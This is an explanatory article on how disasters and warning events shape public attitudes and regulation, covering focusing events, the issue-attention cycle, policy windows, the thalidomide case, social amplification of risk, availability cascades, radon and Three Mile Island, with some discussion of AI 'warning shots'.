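# How disasters and warning events change public attitudes to technology and its regulation

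## What a trigger event is and how it can change rules

A trigger event is a single, widely noticed event that changes public attitudes or government policy on a technology, or that people credit with changing them. Political scientists usually call it a "focusing event". Standard examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance study these cases because many expect some accident or alarming demonstration to make governments act on AI, much as Chernobyl made them act on nuclear safety.

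The amount of harm an event causes is a poor guide to the size of the response. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue from a research group that studies the course of AI, rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory. As of the end of 2023, the same catalogue lists some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research in response to that possibility, but no significant change in policy. Responses differ partly because media and institutions magnify some risks and mute others, which researchers call the social amplification of risk. The response also depends on whether a government has a workable rule ready at the moment of alarm and the votes to pass it.

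### Harm, discovery and demonstration

A trigger event can be an accident, a discovery of harm or a demonstration of what a technology can do. Chernobyl was an accident that did actual harm, while the ozone hole was a scientific discovery of harm already under way. The 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the 2022 release of ChatGPT were demonstrations. Neither event itself hurt anyone, but both changed what people expected to come next. The type of event affects what opponents of new rules can dispute. They can argue about the cause of an accident or the measurements behind a discovery. After a demonstration, they can accept all the facts and still deny that they imply any danger.

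Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" inconsistently. The narrowest definition that AI Impacts collected, from the Effective Altruism Forum, requires a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin by making people worry about the next catastrophe. Neither Three Mile Island nor any AI incident to date meets that definition. A "warning sign" only has to increase concern. A 2017 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" for whatever creates common knowledge that it is now acceptable to act. Other writers use "warning shot" more broadly, for anything that makes an extreme future risk vivid, including ChatGPT. People who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore still disagree about whether it has had a warning shot.

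In the most useful sense, which lies between these extremes, a warning shot is a trigger event that shows a larger future danger while there is still time to prevent it. It does not have to kill anyone, and it still counts as a warning shot if governments respond badly.

### How long attention lasts, and when rules follow

The oldest and most pessimistic of the classic accounts is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). It argues that American public attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle that has little to do with how bad the problem is at the time. In the first, "pre-problem" stage, conditions are often at their worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery" of the problem, along with confidence that society can fix it quickly. In the third, people learn how much a fix would cost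 and how many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. For example, car traffic causes smog, but millions of Americans like driving. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people grow discouraged, others get bored, others feel too threatened to think about the problem, and a newer issue draws attention away. In the long final stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

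Downs thought a burst of public interest could have lasting effects. The agencies and programmes that governments create during it "almost always persist". The Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty, was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue. Problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention afterwards, on average, than problems that have not. On this account, governments have to make rules before the public recognises the costs of solving the problem. This roughly fits the history of government agencies, which tend to appear or reorganise during or just after the peak of public concern. Critics have objected that five stages are too many and that Downs neglected the ways attention can last.

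Downs thought problems were likely to go through the cycle if they hurt a minority, stemmed from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and did not stay exciting for long. Many technological hazards fit that description.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* took up a question that Downs had mostly left alone, which is why some bursts of attention produce laws and most do not. Kingdon had studied the US federal government, and came away rejecting the textbook order in which officials notice a problem, commission options and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, set out the alternative. Three processes run side by side, each at its own pace:

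- In the problem stream, attention lurches from issue to issue. Statistics and reports on existing programmes supply some of the push, and crises supply more.
- In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, trimming them until they look technically feasible, affordable and tolerable to politicians.
- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood determine whether anyone in power wants to act.

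A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Most windows close before anyone passes a law. Because attention shifts faster than people can draft a proposal, the proposal generally has to exist beforehand. Kingdon therefore gave a large role to "policy entrepreneurs", people who keep a favourite solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers already know that a solution exists.

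Researchers have applied Kingdon's scheme widely, perhaps too widely. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They also ask whether researchers can turn the metaphor into something testable. This is a fair worry, because after a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing majority. Fewer studies attempt the harder work of identifying the streams beforehand or examining windows that closed with nothing done.

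Thomas Birkland tried to make at least one part of this measurable. Kingdon had used "focusing event" loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reports his much tighter definition from 1997. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal possible future harm, and that harm must be concentrated on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at virtually the same time. The paper concludes that COVID-19 does not qualify, because it came on slowly and was not confined to one place. Birkland also wrote of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance which disasters will have an effect, and many have none.

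Birkland and Downs both describe public interest fading and leaving little time to legislate, but Birkland was more hopeful about the long-term consequences and held that an event can leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings in the United States also draw political attention repeatedly, but they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to rival camps filling the debate with their own versions of the problem and the remedy. They also cite research on floods and similar disasters that fits poorly with the popular picture of one great shock changing the rules. In that research, single events rarely created an opportunity for new policy, and experience had to accumulate first.

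### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 shows Kingdon's streams meeting, in a case with enough of a record to see what each one contributed.

The proposal for stricter drug rules came before the disaster. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but did not explicitly require them to show that it worked. That law had also followed a disaster. Reform bills had stalled in Congress until 1937, when a company sold an untested liquid medicine made with a chemical relative of antifreeze and patients died. Two decades later Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug prices. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann recounts how the inquiry widened after a former drug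 executive remarked that some of the products did not work. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof of effectiveness, tightened control over drug trials and curbed prices. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. Kelsey thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical data, and returned the application before the 60-day deadline, when it would have taken effect automatically. Early in 1961 a British medical journal reported a link between the drug and nerve damage. Kelsey,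 who had once studied how drugs cross the placenta, asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. Evidence of harm to babies came only late that year, when a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced clusters of missing or stunted limbs to thalidomide. Germany took the drug off the market at once.

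For months this knowledge had almost no political effect in Washington. In April 1962 the cardiologist Helen Taussig, who had seen the injured children in Europe, described them to the FDA and later to Congress. Swann counts a couple of newspaper and wire reports before coverage stopped. By that summer, eight months after the German and British withdrawals, most Americans still knew nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Kefauver's bill was close to failing. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, recalled in Nieman Reports that the senator's opponents had gutted it in a secret meeting.

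A few weeks after that meeting, a Kefauver aide tipped off the *Post* about Kelsey. The paper ran the story on its front page on 15 July 1962. Mintz presented Kelsey as a heroine, a government doctor whose "skepticism and stubbornness" had averted an American tragedy. This time the coverage continued. Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed that Merrell had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" pills. According to Swann, over 1,000 doctors had passed the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, more than 600 of them pregnant. Realtime1960s' *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws* reports that President Kennedy asked for a tougher law on the day of the hearing. Both houses passed one unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October, less than three months after the *Post* story. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited "the national shock" rather than Kefauver's three years of investigation.

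Thalidomide caused some 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, but only about 17 were in the United States. In about seven of those, the parents had brought the drug from abroad, which leaves about ten from Merrell's supposed trials.

The thalidomide scandal added very little to the central idea of a bill that already existed. The main novelty of the 1962 law was the requirement to prove that a drug works. Kefauver had proposed this before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, and it would not have stopped the drug, which seemed to be an effective sedative. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by applying the safety rule of 1938. The scandal did lead to the law's provisions on drug trials, which brought closer FDA monitoring and the informed consent of patients. The case is a very good example of Kingdon's entrepreneurs with a solution in search of a problem.

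The event contributed votes, but not enough to save Kefauver's original aim, price control. The FDA's anniversary exhibit *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* confirms that price control did not survive. Mintz attributed this to the industry, which he said found price competition far more repugnant than any rule on safety or efficacy.

The witnesses' accounts call for some caution, since Mintz had an interest in showing that his story was powerful, and Kefauver's staff had the same interest in their leak. But the sequence of events supports them. Opponents had stripped the bill only weeks before the scandal, and the same Congress then passed a strong version without a dissenting vote. It is reasonable to conclude that Congress would not have passed such a law in 1962 without the scandal, though no one can know whether it would have passed something similar by, say, 1970. The case also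 fits Kingdon's model less neatly than it first appears to. The people with the proposal chose when the public would hear of the problem, so the streams did not meet by chance. Taussig had told Congress about the birth defects before the *Post* ran its story, but that caused no uproar.

### Measuring what an event did

The thalidomide case is good evidence that a disaster can change the law, but poor evidence of how it affects public opinion. Swann and Mintz describe the shock through headlines and votes, but researchers need polls from before and after the event to show that people changed their minds. They usually get these polls in one of three ways.

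The cheapest but least reliable measure of attitude change is recalled change, which means asking people afterwards whether the event altered their view. People tend to reconstruct their old opinions from their present ones, and a lifelong opponent of nuclear power may sincerely report feeling "less favourable" after an accident. Such answers are evidence of how people judge the event, but they do not measure a change in attitude.

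Surveying separate samples before and after an event is better, and far more common, but the sampling error is larger than newspaper reports of polls suggest. If 50 per cent of 1,000 people support a technology before an accident and 45 per cent of a different 1,000 support it afterwards, the standard error of the difference is √(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is about 4.4 points either way, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

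A panel, which puts the same question to the same people twice, measures change much more precisely. If 80 of the 1,000 stop supporting the technology and 30 start, the net fall is again 5 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 2 points because the 890 people who gave the same answer both times add no noise. A panel also shows which people changed their answers. However, some people drop out, and repeated interviews may make people think harder about the subject. Researchers must also have run the first round before an event that nobody expected.

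Any of these designs can mislead if a trend was already under way. If support had been falling by 2 points a year and the two polls are a year apart, only 4 points of a 6-point fall can be attributed to the accident. The same applies to rules. AI Impacts notes that American nuclear regulation was already tightening, and utilities were already cancelling plants, before Three Mile Island. The designs can also mislead if a second event happens close to the first. The catalogue lists the same rise in European opposition to genetically modified food as the result of both mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. A series of polls helps with both problems. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) describes a study by Cavari and Efrat that used 19 national polls in Israel between April 2022 and April 2024,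 which covered both the government's plan to curb the courts and the Hamas attack of October 2023. Partisanship and trust in government strongly influenced the response to one crisis but not the other, a difference that a single pair of polls would have missed.

Differences in question wording can be mistaken for changes in opinion. "Do you favour building more nuclear plants?" and "Do you favour a nuclear plant near your home?" will get different answers at any time, so a researcher who has one question from before an accident and the other from after it can't use them to measure the accident's effect. A reliable comparison needs the same question, repeated over years. The magazine Resources gives the example of the polling firm Roper, which began asking Americans in 1974 which problems troubled them most. In January 1996, 12 per cent named air and water pollution among their chief concerns,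 and 47 per cent named crime.

That result also shows how a change in attitude differs from a change in attention. Resources reported it as part of a paradox in which concern for the environment had become practically universal in America while most Americans had turned their attention to other things. An event can change attitudes or attention alone. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont read another study as showing that the war in Ukraine could make defence a more important issue to people in France without producing a lasting rise in support for defence policies. Pollsters will miss a surge of attention if they ask only whether people are for or against something, and a slow change of mind if they ask only what the most important problem is.

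A change in law can happen without either of the other changes, or fail to happen despite both. Even a new law may change less than it seems to. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, without anyone checking whether those programmes had worked.

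## How society amplifies or dampens a risk

The best-known explanation for why some events draw a larger response than others is the social amplification of risk, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988).

Analysts usually measure risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. By that measure, a plant that kills one worker every year is as risky as a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Most people do not see these risks as equal. They also care whether the victims accepted the risk, whether the burden falls fairly and whether anyone competent is in charge.

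The usual measure also leaves out much of the harm an event can cause. In the late 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, and they lost sales too.

### From the event to its ripple effects

Kasperson and colleagues took the metaphor of amplification from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some signals, weakens others and sends on a new message. In that field "amplification" covers both strengthening and weakening, and they used it the same way.

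The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery of pollution or just a report of exposure to a chemical. Few people experience it directly, and the rest learn of it from the news or from friends, neighbours and colleagues. The information passes through what Kasperson and colleagues call "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, journalists, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Everyone who hears the news is also a station. People at each station take in only part of the information, interpret it with mental shortcuts, judge it by their own values and compare their judgement with that of their peers before passing on a changed message.

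A risk can be amplified or dampened before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were already anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. From the start, the public heard that the chemical was in food and water but didn't hear about exposure through the air.

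People then act on what they have heard. They stop buying a product, protest, sell their houses or demand new rules. These actions have consequences that other people notice and respond to. Kasperson and colleagues compare the spreading effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and sometimes a whole industry or an unrelated technology. The response can also change the physical danger itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

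Four features of the information make amplification more likely:

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage draws attention to a hazard and revives memories of earlier failures, even if the coverage is accurate. Balance may not help much, because reassuring claims do not reliably cancel frightening ones.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and they trust official spokespeople less.
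- **Dramatisation.** Vivid images and worst-case predictions are easy to remember.
- **Symbolic meaning.** Words and images bring associations with them, as "dump" does for a waste site or a mushroom cloud does for nuclear power.

All four were present at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, that grew up beside an old chemical dump. The fullest relevant account is in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). In early 1980 the neighbourhood was on network news almost every day. Scientists disagreed about whether its residents were ill. Residents took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, partly to stay in the news. The state's health commissioner had called Love Canal a "time bomb" in the title of a report.

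### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

The features of the information are only part of the explanation, because some hazards frighten people more than others from the start. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how well scientists understood them and how much control a person had over them. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and two dimensions captured most of the pattern.

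Slovic mapped 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and involuntary, and high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Bicycles were low on both, handguns were dreaded but familiar, and microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not much dreaded. Nuclear reactor accidents and genetic engineering were high on both.

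The more laypeople dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Both lay groups also thought nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, so their rankings reflected more than annual deaths. These findings are based on group averages, so they explain differences between hazards better than differences between people.

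A hazard's place on the map also affects how much an accident seems to reveal about future dangers, which researchers call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and the crash doesn't change what they believe about them. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. Other news can also have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators resigning on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. Even an official assurance that a contaminant is less dangerous than other risks can suggest that officials don't care about the people the contaminant will harm.

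Signal value helps to explain the American reaction to thalidomide, because the news about the "experimental" pills implied that nobody was controlling drug trials. The reaction was not irrational, since a small failure can be good evidence that a larger one is more likely than people had thought, and the number of victims does not reflect this.

### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a narrower explanation of how alarm grows. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, which makes the danger seem more plausible, so people talk about it more.

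Two social processes drive the cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject rely on the apparent beliefs of others. Someone who hears ten worried neighbours may think there is a lot of evidence, although all ten may be relying on the same newspaper story. In a reputational cascade, people say what seems acceptable and keep their doubts to themselves. Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". They resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, but they promote a perception of the problem instead of a solution.

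Love Canal is their main example. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled the canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built there. After the canal overflowed in 1976, local newspapers reported black sludge and children with burns. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, began going door to door and soon led a homeowners' association. That August the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency.

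In May 1980 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Within days, residents held two EPA officials hostage and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Reviewers later rejected the study. According to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned the alarming data risked fierce criticism, which is what a reputational cascade would produce.

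Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, much as Kefauver had a drug bill ready before thalidomide. But public concern lasted longer than Downs's cycle predicts. In 1987 the EPA found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

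Kuran and Sunstein regard most of this as a costly mistake, because later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Those findings give reason to doubt the worst claims, but they are weaker evidence that the site was safe to live on, since hundreds of families had left and their exposure had ended. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems.

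The 1988 model by Kasperson and colleagues describes how people and institutions change a message. Kuran and Sunstein add that people may not believe what they say, so a poll taken at the height of a scare may overstate private concern, and the apparent consensus may be fragile. They also hold that the same facts can support very different public beliefs, depending on whether a cascade starts and which one. If so, even someone who knew everything about a hazard could not predict the public response from that knowledge alone.

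The two accounts also lead to different advice. Kuran and Sunstein readily call some beliefs mistaken and want to protect officials from them by using peer review and cost-benefit analysis and by better insulating civil servants from public pressure. Kasperson and colleagues treat the public's wider concerns as information that technical assessments leave out.

### Tests of amplification

The broadest early test came in 1992, when Ortwin Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazard events in the United States. They related the physical harm from each event to its press coverage, to judgements of how people perceived it and to its wider social and economic effects. Coverage was roughly in line with physical consequences. But the number of people exposed to a hazard had more influence on perceived risk and on the potential for protest than the number killed or injured. Blame also mattered, particularly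 when people thought that a company or agency had managed the risk badly. Because the study compared past events, it cannot establish whether press coverage caused public concern or resulted from it.

Experiments can isolate at least one part of the process. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) passed information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then talked about it with the second, who talked to the third, and so on.

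The facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. Alarming statements survived better than reassuring ones. On the fitted curves, the number of alarming statements at the tenth position was about 24 per cent of the number at the start, compared with 11 per cent for reassuring statements.

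Moussaïd and colleagues summarised the effect on listeners in a simple equation:

new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

One model of how risk messages spread scores people's views from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and scores a message by the proportion of negative statements among its positive and negative ones. Hearing a message closes an estimated 45 per cent of the gap between a person's view and the message's score. A person who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative moves to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.58. Speakers then tilt the message towards their own view before passing it on. In simulations, this was enough to push even a neutral message among neutral people to one extreme or the other after 50 retellings.

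The estimate of *s* deserves some caution. Participants knew almost nothing about triclosan, so the researchers inferred each person's starting view from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics. They subtracted this starting view from the person's final view and from the message, so errors in it would make the two differences correlate even if nobody had influenced anyone. The findings that facts were lost and alarming statements survived do not depend on this measure.

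Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread strengthens the effect. In their experiment, 154 people in 14 chains passed written messages from one person to the next. Half the chains discussed nuclear energy and half discussed food additives, all starting from articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Overall, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about additives did not. However, the difference between the two trends was not significant, and readers' perceived risk rose by about as much for both topics. The experiment is stronger evidence that people are more negative about a dreaded topic than that their messages about it grow more negative at a faster rate.

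Jagiello and Hills also tested whether showing people the original balanced articles would help. At the sixth position they split each chain, so that one participant saw only the previous message and another read the articles as well. The rate of distortion was 20 per cent with the articles and 61 per cent without them, but the articles did not significantly reduce the negativity of what people wrote next. It seems that people can get the facts right and still pick out the frightening ones. The researchers called the remedy ineffectual, which slightly overstates the result, because for nuclear energy the test compared only seven people with seven others and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Prior knowledge had more effect on people's own opinions, since those who said they knew more about the topic changed their view less after reading a negative message.

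Alarm can grow as people pass it on, but it does not always do so. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which acute stress weakened this amplification, so tense or anxious people do not always make a scare worse.

Social media can speed up this process, and they also increase the number of messages. Jagiello and Hills cite a count of Twitter posts mentioning Ebola, which rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States. Posts soon included false claims that the virus spread through air, water and food. Unlike people in a chain, however, most social media users hear from many people at once and can often open the original source. Moussaïd and colleagues left open how amplification works in such networks.

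Recent work has extended the idea to AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* describes an experiment in which about 490 people considered using generative AI for a health consultation. People shown media material that stressed the risks perceived more risk than people shown material that stressed the benefits. This difference in material explained about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors did not explain, a far larger share than whether the AI was a specialist or a general-purpose model. The effect appeared in every version of the experiment, but how long it would last is unknown because the experiment took place in a single session.

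### Attenuation and the example of radon

Kasperson and colleagues gave several American examples of serious risks that drew little concern: smoking, driving without a seat belt, aflatoxins (natural carcinogens) in peanut butter, and radon in houses. Radon, a radioactive gas, makes a useful comparison with nuclear power. It forms as uranium in the ground decays, and it seeps into buildings through cracks in floors and walls. In 2003 the EPA estimated that radon caused about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, mostly among people who had smoked. That is far more deaths than accidents at American nuclear power plants have ever caused.

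Radon lacks most of the qualities that make a hazard alarming. It comes from the ground, so no company is to blame. It kills people one at a time, decades after exposure, through a disease that has other causes, so nobody can tell which patients would have lived without it. Kuran and Sunstein list natural origin, delayed harm and unknown victims among the traits that make people more tolerant of a risk. Radon is also invisible and unfamiliar to many homeowners, which should make it more alarming but rarely does, and this suggests that unfamiliarity has little effect without dread.

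With radon, the "stations" in the 1988 model, meaning the people and organisations that relay information about a risk, have little to pass on. There is no explosion for television crews to film. Homeowners have a reason not to test, because a high reading could lower the value of the house, and people who have not tested have no results to share with their neighbours. Because public concern is low, there is little pressure for rules, and without rules fewer people test.

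Even a remarkable event did not fully break this pattern. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the unfinished Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, set off the plant's radiation alarms as he arrived for work. The source was radon in his family's house. The story made radon a national issue, and in 1988 Congress passed a law that set a goal for indoor air and funded state programmes but did not require homeowners to test or repair their homes.

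People can also dampen a risk by spreading reassurance. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes a game in which a disaster might strike and players could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when they were false. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a version with repeated rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds.

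These results seem to conflict with the chain experiments, in which alarming statements survived better, but the tasks were different. People in the chains were talking about a possible danger from a product, while players in the network had to decide whether a disaster was about to happen to them. People may like to discuss distant dangers but prefer to hear that they themselves are safe. It is encouraging that players improved after the first round, but they played again almost at once, whereas serious accidents with a technology may be decades apart.

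A risk can also lose attention to another risk. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021. They found that coverage of COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks, and believed they were the first to show such an effect with data. A trigger event may therefore change little because it happens during a bigger crisis.

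Kasperson and colleagues recognised that some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could function while worrying about every hazard. The harm it can do is hard to study because a neglected risk leaves few headlines, protests or polls to count. Researchers have therefore paid more attention to scares, which may make overreaction look more common than it is.

### Amplified compared with what?

The sociologist Arie Rip raised the most basic objection in 1988, the year the framework appeared. Calling a risk amplified seems to imply that there is a correct level of concern, and Rip asked whether the term described a miscalculation or was a judgement on the public. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, an essay by a risk researcher at the Scottish institute, develops the point. A researcher can count tweets about the Zika virus, but the framework doesn't specify how many would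 be too many. People can also use "amplified" to dismiss a concern and "attenuated" to demand action on a risk. Disputes over how much safety is enough are partly political, and a death rate alone cannot settle them.

Kasperson and colleagues anticipated some of this. In their original paper, they deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and they treat social responses as part of what determines the size of a risk. This answer is only partly convincing, because they open with the puzzle that events technical experts judge minor have large effects. In practice they use expert estimates of direct harm as the baseline, even though they reject them as the final word.

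Critics also object that the framework can explain any outcome afterwards. If the public reacts strongly, the stations are taken to have amplified the risk, and if it does not, they are taken to have attenuated it. The James Hutton Institute essay calls much of the framework truisms, since almost anything has larger consequences if it gets more publicity. It adds that the metaphor fails for attenuation, because ignoring a danger can make it worse. Before the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017, the risk had gone largely unnoticed for years, but people agreed on this only after the disaster.

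Kasperson and colleagues replied that they had offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" instead of a finished theory, and they left open whether a later theory could predict public responses. That is a fair defence of the 1988 paper, but it also concedes that the framework cannot yet forecast which events will matter. The theory of availability cascades has much the same weakness. It allows the same facts to lead to alarm or to calm, which makes it very hard to refute.

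Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a baseline that does not depend on the "true" risk. In the chain experiments, the baseline is the original set of articles, so anyone can check whether later messages are more negative. Bryce and colleagues compared the coverage of each event with ordinary risk news in the same category, such as health or technology, and identified 14 events that stood out. Neither method measures how worried people should have been. For historical cases, it is usually best to compare events that did similar direct harm but drew very different responses, and check whether dread, signal value, blame or news coverage differed as the theory predicts.

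## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The American nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, while the Soviet one at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within three months and spread fallout across Europe. Americans nevertheless came to think of them as a pair. Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004) cites a Baltimore newspaper that said in 1989 that both symbolized the impossibility of using nuclear power safely.

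### The accident in Pennsylvania

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that removed heat from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water escaped as steam.

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how the instruments misled the operators. The control room showed the valve as closed, and no gauge measured how much water covered the fuel. The operators relied on the water level in a connected tank, which looked high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The fuel overheated and much of it melted.

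A very similar accident had nearly happened in 1977, when a valve failed in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An operator noticed in time and closed a second valve. That year Carlyle Michelson, an engineer and NRC consultant, drafted an analysis of how the water level in that tank could mislead operators. The NRC and the reactor's designer, Babcock and Wilcox, received drafts, but neither followed them up.

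Very little radiation escaped. According to the NRC, the two million people nearest the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem, which is about what people in the area receive from natural sources in a year. A federal team estimated that the release would eventually cause about one fatal cancer. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an anti-nuclear group, predicted hundreds or thousands of deaths and argued that the radiation had drifted beyond the monitors in still air. Aerial surveys did not support his argument, and later health studies found no rise in cancer.

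Public alarm rose sharply on the Friday. The utility and some NRC officials had spent two days giving reassurances that proved too optimistic, and engineers had since found a hydrogen bubble in the reactor that might block cooling. One senior NRC engineer urged the commissioners to begin an evacuation, but they wanted better information first. The governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave. More than 100,000 people fled the area, according to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article in ETHW, an online history of engineering. Most could return within days.

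That afternoon two NRC officials told reporters that a meltdown was possible but unlikely. A news agency reported that the country faced "the ultimate risk of a meltdown", and the NRC issued a press release denying any "imminent danger" of one. Large parts of the core had already melted, but nobody knew this until years later. Walker thinks that Thornburgh would have ordered a full evacuation if officials had understood the reactor's condition.

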